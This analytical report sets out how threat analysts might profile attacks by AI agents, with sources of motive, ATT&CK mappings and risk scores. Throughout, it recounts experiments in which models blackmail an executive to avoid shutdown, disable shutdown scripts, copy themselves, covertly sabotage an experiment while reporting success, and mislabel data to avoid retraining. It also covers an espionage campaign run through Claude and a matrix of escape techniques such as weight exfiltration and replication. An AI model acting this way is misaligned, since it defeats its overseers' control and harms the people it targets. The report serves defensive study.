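In the simplest case, an AI agent attacks because a person ordered it to. The motive is then human, and what analysts know about extortionists or spies still applies, except that the agent may work faster and longer than the person could.

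An outsider who hijacks an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads also has a human motive. But the outsider can use only what that agent can reach, so the choice of victim depends partly on who has deployed a badly protected agent.

The third source is a task, or a reward, that the attack happens to serve. A reward here is a score that developers use in training, which makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. Wijk and colleagues interpret the agents at Hugging Face as mostly seeking information about how a test would be scored. The victim of such an attack may have nothing that a thief would want.

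The last source is a subgoal that an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) traces the idea to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that efficient goal-directed systems would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to avoid being switched off during the game. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same subgoals. The argument is about what would be useful to such a system, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given model acts on it.

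| Source | Likely targets | When the attack stops |
|---|---|---|
| A person's order | Whatever serves that person's motive | When the person has what they want, gives up or loses access to the model |
| Planted instructions | Whatever the hijacked agent can already reach | When the agent has carried them out or its operator removes them; it may start again if it rereads them |
| A task or reward | Anyone who holds something useful for the task, however unrelated their business | When the agent finishes the task, exhausts its budget or loses its operator's permission to run; a blocked route may only lead to another |
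| Subgoal: resources | Poorly guarded computers, credentials and money | No natural end while more would still help |
| Subgoal: avoiding shutdown | The people and systems able to switch the agent off, usually its own operator's | When the threat of shutdown has passed or the shutdown succeeds |

These sources combine. For example, an agent under a criminal's orders may also collect passwords nobody asked for because they will be useful later. The agents at OpenAI took administrator control of an internal service while pursuing a test result, which looks like acquiring resources for a task. Outside the laboratory, there is less evidence that agents try to avoid shutdown, and Chin knows of no confirmed case.

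### The blackmail experiment

The best-known laboratory evidence is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and others published with Anthropic in June 2025. As Chin recounts it, the researchers gave each of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other companies an ordinary business task in a simulated corporate email system. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to pursue its goal.

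Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, according to *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an online essay defending such tests. Across the scenarios, most models resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or something similar. Explicit instructions not to blackmail or leak information reduced this behaviour but did not stop it.

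In a summary reproduced in the forum thread *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, Lynch names two factors, each sufficient to produce the behaviour: a conflict between the agent's goal and its developers' goals, and a threat to replace the agent or reduce its autonomy. Both factors correspond to subgoals on Omohundro's list, and in the blackmail scenario the model targeted the person about to switch it off.

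A model threatened with shutdown also has milder options than blackmail. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of models' reasoning in this scenario, sorts their responses into a range from acceptance and appeals to the model's business value, through impersonating the chief executive and reporting the executive's misconduct to the board, to explicit blackmail. An analyst who knows only that an agent is trying to avoid shutdown therefore knows whom to warn, but can't predict whether the agent will argue its case or commit a crime.

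Chin also reports two simpler experiments. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still did so in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying it would soon be replaced. o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of runs and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1% once the researchers removed the goal. The behaviour varied greatly between models and with a sentence or two of instruction, so an analyst can't assume that an AI will resist shutdown as they can assume that an extortionist wants money.

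### Were the scenarios too contrived?

A common criticism of the blackmail experiment is that no real office looks like this. The emails in one inbox reveal both the affair and the same-day shutdown, and leave the model no alternative. Critics such as the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model recognises a story built to make blackmail tempting and simply continues it. Lynch says he went through hundreds of prompts before Claude blackmailed anyone.

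The blogger thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, replies that the main danger of an unrealistic test is that a model may recognise it and behave well for the occasion. If the model does the harmful thing anyway, the lack of realism doesn't reassure him. The essay in defence of contrived tests adds that the behaviour appeared in models from every major provider. This surprised Lynch too, because he had searched for the prompts with Claude and they then worked on the other models.

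The critics are right that the 96% figure describes only the scenario found after a search through hundreds of prompts, and nobody should enter it in a risk assessment as the chance that an office assistant will turn to blackmail. But a blackmail email can harm the executive who receives it even if the model was only writing a story. The story explanation matters because it changes what an analyst should watch for. If a model is protecting its goal, the danger should rise with the threat to that goal, but if it is continuing a story, names and dramatic details will also matter.

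*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, gives evidence for the story explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the goal was the same under every name. The paper concludes that Anthropic's safety training at the time had consisted almost entirely of chat, with little on acting through tools. In unfamiliar situations, according to the paper, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Such a habit left over from training is a fifth source of hostile behaviour, and it may have no goal that an analyst could discover.

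### What the newer tests found

Kutasov and colleagues also reduced the behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar scenarios, but the average rate across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The Next Web (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the original evaluation.

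That zero may be misleading, because Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations close to a test can suppress the measured behaviour without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and hardly ever blackmailed, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for new failures by some of the team behind the original study. In one simulation, a project lead at an AI company had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly. In one, it made the experiment ineffective by replacing a data file with zeros, then reported success. Kimi K2.6 acted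 covertly once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes blocked or altered the work and told the team. Gemini mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The researchers caution that the counts do not rank the models, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly using Gemini itself.

Another of their experiments comes close to a controlled test of motive. They asked models to judge whether an AI in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had always refused on ethical grounds, so the right label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt said this about the other label instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's error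 rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the stated consequence must have made much of the difference. Of all AI behaviours, this one best fits the STIX value "ideology". Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts on matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

Anyone who has an AI agent's model and prompt can come close to running the agent through the same situation many times with one fact changed, which no analyst can do with a human extortionist.

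### Can punishment deter an AI attacker?

The argument that the threat of punishment cannot work on an AI attacker runs roughly as follows:

1. A threat of punishment deters an attacker only if the attacker takes it into account before acting.
2. The punishment must also cost the attacker more than the attack would gain.
3. An AI agent has no money, liberty or reputation of its own, and its run may be over before anyone investigates.
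4. So no punishment can deter an AI agent.

The first two premises, about deterrence in general, seem sound. The labelling experiment shows that a stated consequence can change a model's output, so an agent can meet the first premise in a limited sense.

The third premise is true of the punishments that courts impose, but it is less clear that nothing else could deter an agent. Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told that they would never run again. They could have done so in order to finish their maths problems, without any wish to live. In these experiments the threat of shutdown provoked the misconduct instead of deterring it, but the models in the blackmail scenario faced shutdown whatever they did. Deterrence would mean telling an agent that it will be shut down if it attacks and left running if it does not, and none of these experiments tested that offer.

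The Hugging Face case gives a discouraging hint of how deterrence might work on AI agents. The agents expected a scorer, which stopped them from handing in the answer they had obtained by cheating but also gave them a reason to break into another company. Punishment may therefore be able to deter an AI agent, but a defender who relies on a threat should expect some agents to work on avoiding detection instead.

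Most agents have somebody behind them, and people and companies can be deterred. A criminal who directs an agent can go to prison whether or not he typed the commands, and so can an outsider who hijacks one. The developer or operator of an overstepping agent never wanted the attack, so a penalty has to work by making carelessness expensive. Fines and lost customers can do that, giving a company more reason to check its isolation before a test and to act on the first alert. Deterrence therefore still largely works, but it has to take effect earlier. Liability may persuade a developer to prevent a future attack, but it does not stop an agent that is already inside a network. If an agent has escaped, the only party left to fine may be whoever let it escape.

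Strategists also speak of deterrence by denial, which means persuading attackers that they will fail. A criminal who meets strong defences usually tries a different victim, but a task-driven agent still needs the same result and may try another route to it. The agent at the Medicare portal found a way around refusals. Lynch and colleagues cite a case in which an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The rejection kept the code out, but it also led the agent to publish a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

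Refusing was still right, but a defender who blocks such an agent should ask what else would get it the same result, and who might be in the way. It would help to know how often agents choose an honest alternative, such as reporting that the task can't be done. The 2025 blackmail scenario can't show this, because the researchers deliberately removed the harmless options. Chin recommends that developers avoid setting tasks an agent can finish only by evading supervision, but the victim of somebody else's agent has no say in which tasks it is given.

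### Describe the behaviour or read the task?

Some analysts would drop intent altogether and record only what an attacker does, and they have good precedents. ATT&CK catalogues attackers' conduct, and none of the six attributes in Zhang's profile of human attackers is a motive. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), which studies the blackmail scenario, instructs its grader to classify a model's actions and ignore its private reasoning. Lynch and colleagues treat such reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what produced the action. Recording only behaviour also avoids attributing to software feelings it lacks.

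But behaviour alone is a poor guide to what comes next. Suppose two agents log in to the supplier's website with stolen passwords and copy the same delivery records. One works for the extortion group and will look for the backups next. The other is reconciling March's figures and will leave once it has the records. The supplier needs to know which agent it is dealing with, but their logs may be identical until the first starts looking for the backups or the second leaves.

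The opposing position is that an AI agent's purpose is often better documented than any human motive. Analysts infer a criminal's motive from his choice of victims, and he may lie about it or not know it himself. An agent's task is usually written down. The operator can produce the prompt, the record of every step and the model itself, and can rerun the scenario with one detail changed. This seems right for overstepping agents. The supplier could learn more from one telephone call to the haulage company than from a week of studying logs.

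It has two limits. First, analysts may not have access to the documents, which belong to the operator. The operator may be a criminal, a competitor or, as in the Hugging Face attack, a company that hasn't yet noticed anything. Second, a task does not determine how an agent will pursue it. Lynch and colleagues put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional company founder who had paid himself $35,000 and wanted the payment removed from the company's records. In 13 of 20 runs, the model tampered with the records. In another run of the same scenario, it reported him to the company's lawyer and warned the investors. An analyst who had profiled the model as either the founder's accomplice or a whistleblower would have been wrong in some runs.

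Intent is therefore worth keeping in the record, in a reduced form. While an attack is under way and its source is unknown, analysts have to work from behaviour. Any purpose they record is a guess, and they should state how confident they are in it. Once they find the operator, they should ask for the exact task and record it under goals, along with who set it and what would count as finishing it. The supplier could then check whether the haulage agent already has all of March's records. If it does and is still logging in, the task no longer explains its behaviour.

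## Mapping AI attackers to the catalogue of attack techniques

Until analysts know who or what is behind an attack, they have to describe it by what the attacker does, usually in ATT&CK terms. MITRE compiled that catalogue from intrusions by people. If AI systems take the same steps, the same entries will apply, and a security team can keep using ATT&CK to find gaps in its defences. Anthropic has published a large test of this, based on accounts whose users misused its Claude models.

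### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, identified the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. All 13,873 resulting observations fitted existing entries, and together they covered all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques (narrower variants of a technique).

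| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion of any kind | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Privilege escalation and impact | 22.5% |
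| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help preparing their attacks. If they had attacked the haulage company, they would have asked Claude to write and disguise the remote-control program, then typed the commands themselves once they were inside. Lateral movement, which means moving from one computer in a network to another, made up only 0.7% of all observations.

The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, but activity shifted somewhat towards the inside of victims' networks. Account discovery, in which an intruder lists the user accounts on a system, became 8.9% more frequent and automated exfiltration 6.2% more frequent, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Over the same period, the share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

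They also looked for what the riskiest accounts had in common, and found that two things analysts often rely on were poor guides. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with its risk score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. Either factor alone would account for only 7 or 8% of the variation in risk (the square of the correlation). Technical sophistication is the first of the six attributes in Zhang's profile of human attackers, so an analyst who used that profile on these accounts would have started with a weak predictor.

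Lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had a mean risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The highest-risk accounts were also three to five times as likely as the rest to use Claude for certain other tasks inside a network, such as extracting passwords from a computer's memory or installing a web shell, a hidden page that lets an intruder run commands on a web server.

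These results come from one company, which could see only what people did with Claude. A user who wrote malware with Claude and then moved through the victim's network by hand, or with another company's model, would appear in the table as someone who only prepared for an attack. The 832 accounts are also a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because their activity was detailed enough to map. Long operations probably leave more detail than a single request for a phishing email, so the sample probably overrepresents them.

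The rise from 33% to 56% is also hard to interpret because, as Guru and colleagues accept, Anthropic's detection improved during the year and may explain part of it. They also write that the number of people using AI for attacks is growing, which may well be true, but a rising share of risky accounts within a selected sample can't establish it.

The finding about lateral movement depends on how Anthropic built its score. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement, password extraction and web shells as the activities with the highest risk weight in their scoring, so the scoring itself may produce part of the correlation. They checked for this kind of circularity with technical skill by removing it from the score, which left the top six accounts in the same order and hardly changed the ranking of the others. They report no such check for lateral movement. Some of the counts are also small.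 Fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for remote services such as SSH, one of the techniques said to distinguish the highest-risk group.

### A risk score that adds

Anthropic calls its score ARiES, short for AI Risk Enablement Score. It has the same three ingredients as the usual formula but adds them:

ARiES = threat (0 to 35) + vulnerability (0 to 35) + impact (0 to 30)

The threat part covers the user's intent, skill, efforts to avoid detection and any links to known groups. Claude itself grades the skill. Impact covers the actual or potential damage. "Vulnerability" has changed its meaning, however. In the usual formula it is a weakness in the victim's system, but here it is the model's capacity to help with the requested harm, with extra points for interfaces that make automation easier. (Those extra points seem to make little difference in practice, since accounts that used only the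 chat window came out about as risky as those that used only Anthropic's coding agent.)

Guru and colleagues explain in a note that they add the components of risk instead of multiplying them because a single zero would make the whole product zero. They give two examples. In one, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent unintentionally creates an exploit that could spread from computer to computer. In the other, someone openly sets out to build malware and succeeds, but there are no known victims yet. Multiplication would give both a risk of zero, the first for lack of intent and the second for lack of impact, although Anthropic would want to know about both.

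Some invented scores show how much difference this makes. Suppose each of the three ingredients is scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally. The inexperienced user gets 0 for threat, 0.9 for vulnerability and 0.8 for impact. A second user, who had some bad intentions and got some help from Claude that could have led to some damage, gets 0.4 for each.

| | Inexperienced user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
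| Scores | 0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Product | 0 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 |
| Mean | (0 + 0.9 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.57 | (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.40 |

The inexperienced user ranks above the second user by the mean but below by the product. With Anthropic's own weights, the inexperienced user would again rank higher, with a total of 55.5 against the second user's 40.

The reversal depends on the exact zero. If an analyst isn't sure the inexperienced user is innocent and enters 0.1 for threat, the product becomes 0.072, slightly above the second user's 0.064. So some of the trouble that Guru and colleagues blame on multiplication comes from entering "none" when the evidence only supports "unknown". Defenders should take the same care with overstepping agents. OpenAI had no wish to harm Hugging Face, but an analyst who scored that as zero threat would have calculated that OpenAI's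 agents posed no risk to Hugging Face.

Adding also has a drawback, because it can rank an asset highly even when the attacker can't reach it. Suppose the haulage company keeps copies of its contracts on offline tapes in a locked cupboard. The extortion group wants them (0.8) and losing them would be a disaster (1.0), but the group can't reach them over the network (0). The mean is 0.6, which would put the tapes ahead of many systems that the group can get into. The product is zero, which correctly puts them at the bottom of the list of things to protect from this group.

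An AI company deciding which accounts to investigate has reason to add rather than multiply, because it wants to notice a dangerous combination before it is complete. A company ranking its own systems should keep multiplying, as it must for any estimate of expected loss. Guru and colleagues say that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so defenders shouldn't enter an ARiES score in a risk register as a likelihood.

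### An ordinary profile with the maximum score

GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude as a directed agent, had the highest ARiES score of any account holder, 100 out of 100. Anthropic noticed its activity in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group was backed by the Chinese state and targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

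The operators entered a target, and their scaffolding split the attack into small technical tasks for several instances of Claude, which mostly used standard open-source security-testing tools. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and each task looked harmless on its own. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours working through a stolen database and sorting the contents by their value to a spy. A person then spent five to twenty minutes approving what to keep.

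People also had to approve the use of stolen credentials to move further into a network. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own, at a peak rate of several operations per second. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude frequently overstated its findings, sometimes reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything.

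Little about this campaign stands out when it is mapped to ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics, a profile similar to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. They conclude that GTG-1002 was distinguished by its orchestration, because the group had built scaffolding that let Claude chain techniques together and decide what to probe next.

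This is a plausible reading of the campaign, but the score of 100 is weak evidence for it because ARiES has no component for orchestration. A state-backed group with clear intent that used a coding agent to break into government agencies would get most of the available points even if a person had typed every command. The record of who did what is better evidence, since it shows hours of work by Claude and minutes of work by people.

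The number of techniques recorded for an attacker also depends on who does the mapping. MITRE has mapped the same campaign and lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Anthropic's list includes remote access over SSH and the exploitation of remote services, both of which count as lateral movement. MITRE mentions lateral movement in its summary of the campaign but lists no technique for it. So even for the best-known case, two organisations that know ATT&CK well differ on whether to record the tactic that was the strongest marker of risk in Anthropic's study. An analyst who compares two attackers by their technique lists should first check that the same team made both lists.

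### How far to trust the GTG-1002 report

Critics soon objected that Anthropic's report gave other defenders nothing to check. The report names no victims and contains no file hashes, network addresses or domain names, the indicators of compromise that a security company usually publishes when it exposes an espionage group. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, because the report ends by recommending that security teams use AI for defence.

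Anthropic may have left these details out because the group relied on widely available tools, whose hashes would have identified many innocent security testers, or because the victims asked for confidentiality. But the addresses of the group's servers would have been useful. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic can confirm who the attackers were or whether Claude's share of the work was nearer 90% than 50%. MITRE's entry doesn't settle either question, because it draws on Anthropic's own publications.

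Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 is no longer the only evidence that an AI agent can carry out most of an intrusion. In an attack on Hugging Face, agents chose the steps, and the victim, the operator and outside investigators each examined records of the attack. The specific claims about GTG-1002 still depend on Anthropic's account.

### Does orchestration need an entry of its own?

Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no identifier for an agent that runs a whole attack, decides in real time where to go next or acts without human intervention. They propose adding categories to ATT&CK that would apply across the existing techniques and record such behaviour.

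The haulage company example shows why this might matter. Two extortion groups could take the same eleven steps, from collecting staff names to encrypting the files, with one spending nine working days inside the network and the other using an agent that finishes in an afternoon. The two attacks would have identical rows in an ATT&CK table, but the company would have more than a week to notice a stolen password in the first and only a few hours in the second. Security teams use ATT&CK's identifiers to compare incidents, track trends and measure what they can detect, so something without an identifier is easily left out of all three, even if every analyst on the case knew about it.

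The objection is that orchestration does not fit the catalogue, because a technique serves one aim at one stage of an attack, while orchestration runs through every stage and has no aim of its own. Human groups also chain techniques and change their plans halfway, and ATT&CK has never had an entry for skilled leadership. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes MITRE's approach as treating AI as something that makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions.

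Google's threat analysts similarly found that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers in the cases they investigate still using stolen credentials and unpatched systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* quotes this finding from their November 2026 report. The analysts see speed and scale as the new challenge.

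An entry for orchestration would also be hard to apply in practice, because a victim's logs contain commands, and analysts have to infer whether a person or an AI chose them. Unlike the 30 or so targets, Anthropic could see Claude at work because Claude ran on its systems. If most victims lack that view, many of the cases recorded under the entry will be guesses.

This second objection is weaker than it looks, because MITRE already accepts techniques that victims can't see. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), an entry created in March, covers attackers who ask a chatbot to help them choose targets or find email addresses. MITRE concedes that much of this happens outside the victim's view and advises defenders to look for later stages of the attack. But these attackers have a definite aim, reconnaissance, which gives the entry a natural place in the catalogue that orchestration lacks.

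Orchestration may also no longer distinguish the most dangerous attackers. In late 2025, GTG-1002 had to build its own scaffolding. A year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Google found that ready-made frameworks for running groups of agents were increasingly popular with both criminals and state-backed groups. If anyone can download the scaffolding, analysts will soon learn as little from knowing that an attacker used AI orchestration as they do from knowing that an attacker developed capabilities with Claude, which 69% of accounts did.

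For these reasons it seems better to treat orchestration as a property of the attacker or the campaign, and to record how much of it there was. Google already does something like this with a numbered scale. According to Enikos' *Google* (2026), a Greek news report, Google's analysts put the current threat at Stage 5, in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. GTG-1002 seems to have met that description in September 2025. But a single number doesn't show that GTG-1002's operators chose every target and approved every break-in, while Claude did nearly all the searching. An analyst could record this by noting, beside each technique in the ordinary list, who probably chose the step, how confident the analyst is, and how long the step took.

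This would give Guru and colleagues most of what they want without a new technique. It would also reveal a confusion in their proposal, which lists autonomous target selection among the behaviours that distinguish the highest-risk actors and that ATT&CK can't express. The people behind GTG-1002 selected its targets, so OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face are the better example of autonomous target selection.

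Some agent behaviours could still warrant their own entries. For example, if malware on a victim's computer regularly queried a language model for the next command to run, that would be a way of controlling the malware, and the victim could see the traffic. ATT&CK can add such behaviour once analysts have seen it in real attacks, as it has always done with new methods.

### What MITRE has changed since

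MITRE has released two versions of ATT&CK since the one Guru and colleagues used. Version 19 came out on 28 April 2026, five weeks before their study. It added the entry on querying AI services and one called Generate Content, and MITRE's list for GTG-1002 dates from the same version. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe the biggest change to the catalogue of attacks on companies as the split of the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Defence evasion was the most common tactic in Anthropic's data, so anyone comparing those 832 accounts with newer cases will have to reclassify a large part of the observations.

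Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the main additions, along with a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems. The catalogue of attacks on companies grew from 222 to 227 techniques and from 475 to 479 sub-techniques. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study site for security exams, lists nine additions, which agrees with those totals. One of them is AI prompt injection, the technique the extortion group used when it planted instructions in its invoice.

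MITRE's summary of version 20 mentions no category that cuts across techniques, and the number of tactics stayed at 15. Anthropic said in June that it was in active discussions with MITRE about this. So far MITRE has handled AI much as it handled ransomware, adding particular actions after attackers have used them and leaving the prose descriptions to cover who chose each action. For example, the summary in its GTG-1002 entry describes agents doing most of the work with little human involvement, but a program that reads only the identifiers would find almost no sign of this. The closest identifier records that the attacker had obtained an AI tool.

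### Attacks by AI and attacks on AI

MITRE keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), which covers attacks in which an AI system is the target. People easily confuse it with the parts of ATT&CK that deal with AI. According to the security company Akto, ATLAS contained 16 tactics, about 84 techniques and 42 case studies in November 2025. Most of the tactics correspond to ones in ATT&CK, but two have no real equivalent there, namely gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on one.

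Whether an analyst needs ATT&CK or ATLAS depends on what the attacker did and to what kind of system. The agents at Hugging Face were AI systems, but they used stolen credentials and a malicious file against ordinary servers, so their actions belong in ATT&CK. When the extortion group hides an instruction in an invoice and the haulage company's agent obeys it, the hijacking is an attack on an AI system and belongs in ATLAS. The agent then emails the customer contracts to an outsider, which is exfiltration and belongs in ATT&CK. The GTG-1002 operators also acted against an AI system by deceiving Claude about who they were, so a full record of that campaign would draw on both catalogues.

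The division between ATT&CK and ATLAS is becoming less clear. If ATT&CK now includes prompt injection, both cover the most common way of hijacking an agent. That probably helps the haulage company, whose security team checks its defences against ATT&CK and may never have looked at ATLAS. MITRE (2026) has also been developing exercises in which defenders rehearse attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

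Neither catalogue has much information on why an agent oversteps. Nobody attacked OpenAI's models in July 2026, so there was no attacker for ATLAS to describe, and ATT&CK applies only from the agents' first hostile step.

### A matrix for agents beyond control

Escaped agents are also hard to map because ATT&CK includes only techniques that attackers have been seen using, and hardly any have been seen from escaped agents so far. In 2026 a security practitioner published a first version of a matrix, modelled on ATT&CK, that tries to describe in advance how an agent might escape its developer's control and keep running, and invited corrections. The matrix assumes that the agent is already working against its developer's intentions and is at least as capable as the best current models, and it treats the agent as an intelligent insider.

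The matrix has six tactics, in a rough order of escalation:

- discovery, in which the agent learns about its surroundings
- defence evasion
- resource acquisition, which covers money, computers and human help
- exfiltration, in which it copies out data or its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- replication, in which it runs copies of itself elsewhere
- persistence, in which it stays in operation despite attempts to remove it

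Because most of this has never happened outside a laboratory, the author grades every technique by the evidence that an agent could do it.

| Level | Meaning | Techniques at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Agents have done it from start to finish | 4 | Finding passwords and keys in the agent's own environment |
| Partial | Agents have done part of it | 15 | Setting up a running copy on unmonitored computers |
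| Theoretical | Researchers have suggested it | 2 | Copies that go on replicating without outside help |
| Proposed | The author suggests it | 4 | Adapting the model to run on consumer hardware |

ATT&CK tends to lag behind attackers, and grading techniques is a sensible response. It lets defenders prepare for attacks that haven't happened while keeping them separate from those that have. The four techniques graded "Full" all involve looking around, finding secrets, or collecting and removing an organisation's data. None involves the agent copying itself, which suggests defenders should worry about theft by an agent well before self-spreading agents.

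The author warns, however, that many of the grades come from evaluations at least a year old and that newer models can probably do more. In one entry, the author doubts that agents could organise themselves into a large compartmentalised network, because groups of agents had tended to fail when one member's errors spread to the rest. The 1,200 agents on the message board at OpenAI weaken that doubt because they cooperated for days, although they were not compartmentalised. At least one grade of Full appears to rest on GTG-1002, in which Claude sorted stolen data by its value. Those agents were following orders, so the case shows that an agent can do such work but not whether one would do it after escaping.

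The matrix as a whole also grades capability and assumes hostile behaviour, so defenders can't use it to estimate propensity, meaning how often an agent would attempt these techniques in given conditions. It is more useful as a list of what an agent could reach. Many of its early entries begin with tools, files and credentials that the operator gave the agent for its ordinary work, and a company can already check which of those its own agents hold.

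## Profiles and threat models that include an AI attacker

A threat model describes what could go wrong in one system, such as a haulage company's backup server, and it can cover attackers nobody has studied. A profile describes an attacker, such as an extortion group, and every haulier the group might attack can use the same one. Profiles of AI attackers are hard to write because few of these attackers have a history to describe. Threat models are hard to write too, since the attacker may be part of the system, such as one of the company's own agents. A company can start on a threat model by listing the tools, files and credentials its agents hold.

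A coding agent shows both difficulties. Suppose the haulage company has three programmers, who maintain a website where customers track their deliveries. When a customer reports a wrong arrival time, a programmer passes the report to the agent. The agent edits the code in the repository (the company's shared code store) and starts the build system, which tests the code and puts it into service. The agent also has a credential for the company's cloud account so that it can read error logs and change settings on the live website. Nobody thought to limit the credential to those tasks, so the agent can also delete the customer database.

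### Two profiles from June 2026

Bollinger and colleagues believe they were the first to apply a formal profiling framework from threat intelligence to a non-human attacker. They chose the Diamond Model because analysts already know it, can fill it in from what they observe, and can leave corners blank. They profile only AI systems that no human is directing, which excludes agents carrying out a criminal's orders.

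The first profile is of a power-seeking agent. In the scenario, an AI company changes the reward function of an agent in its research department. The agent works out that the next evaluation may lead to it being modified or shut down. Over several weeks, it obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to outside servers. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. The copies later earn cryptocurrency by reporting software flaws for bounties, and use it to pay for more computing power.

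In the other profile, institutional compromise, the AI system causes harm from within its assigned role, without escaping. In its scenario, a defence ministry puts an AI system in charge of military supplies and judges it by efficiency. The system starts to reroute supplies and choose contractors in ways the commanders did not intend, and its explanations satisfy anyone who asks. Six months later, the forces depend on the system's arrangements, and when fighting disrupts the supply chain, forward positions run short of supplies.

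The table sets both profiles beside the agents that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks after the paper appeared.

| Corner | Power-seeking agent | Institutional compromise | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A frontier model with scaffolding, and its copies; it protects itself because that serves its goal | A system the institution deployed; it pursues the measure it was given | About 700 agents running two models; they wanted a better test result |
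| Capability | Long technical tasks and evasion, both improving as it gains computing power | Authorised access, wide powers of decision, convincing explanations | Finding and using credentials, running code on other companies' servers, sharing methods |
| Infrastructure | The developer's computers, then stolen or rented ones | Whatever the institution provided | OpenAI's computers for the models; a rented environment and Hugging Face's own machines for the attack |
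| Victim | The developer, then cloud providers and the public, all incidental to its search for resources | The institution, then those who depend on it | Hugging Face, for what it might reveal about the test; also OpenAI |

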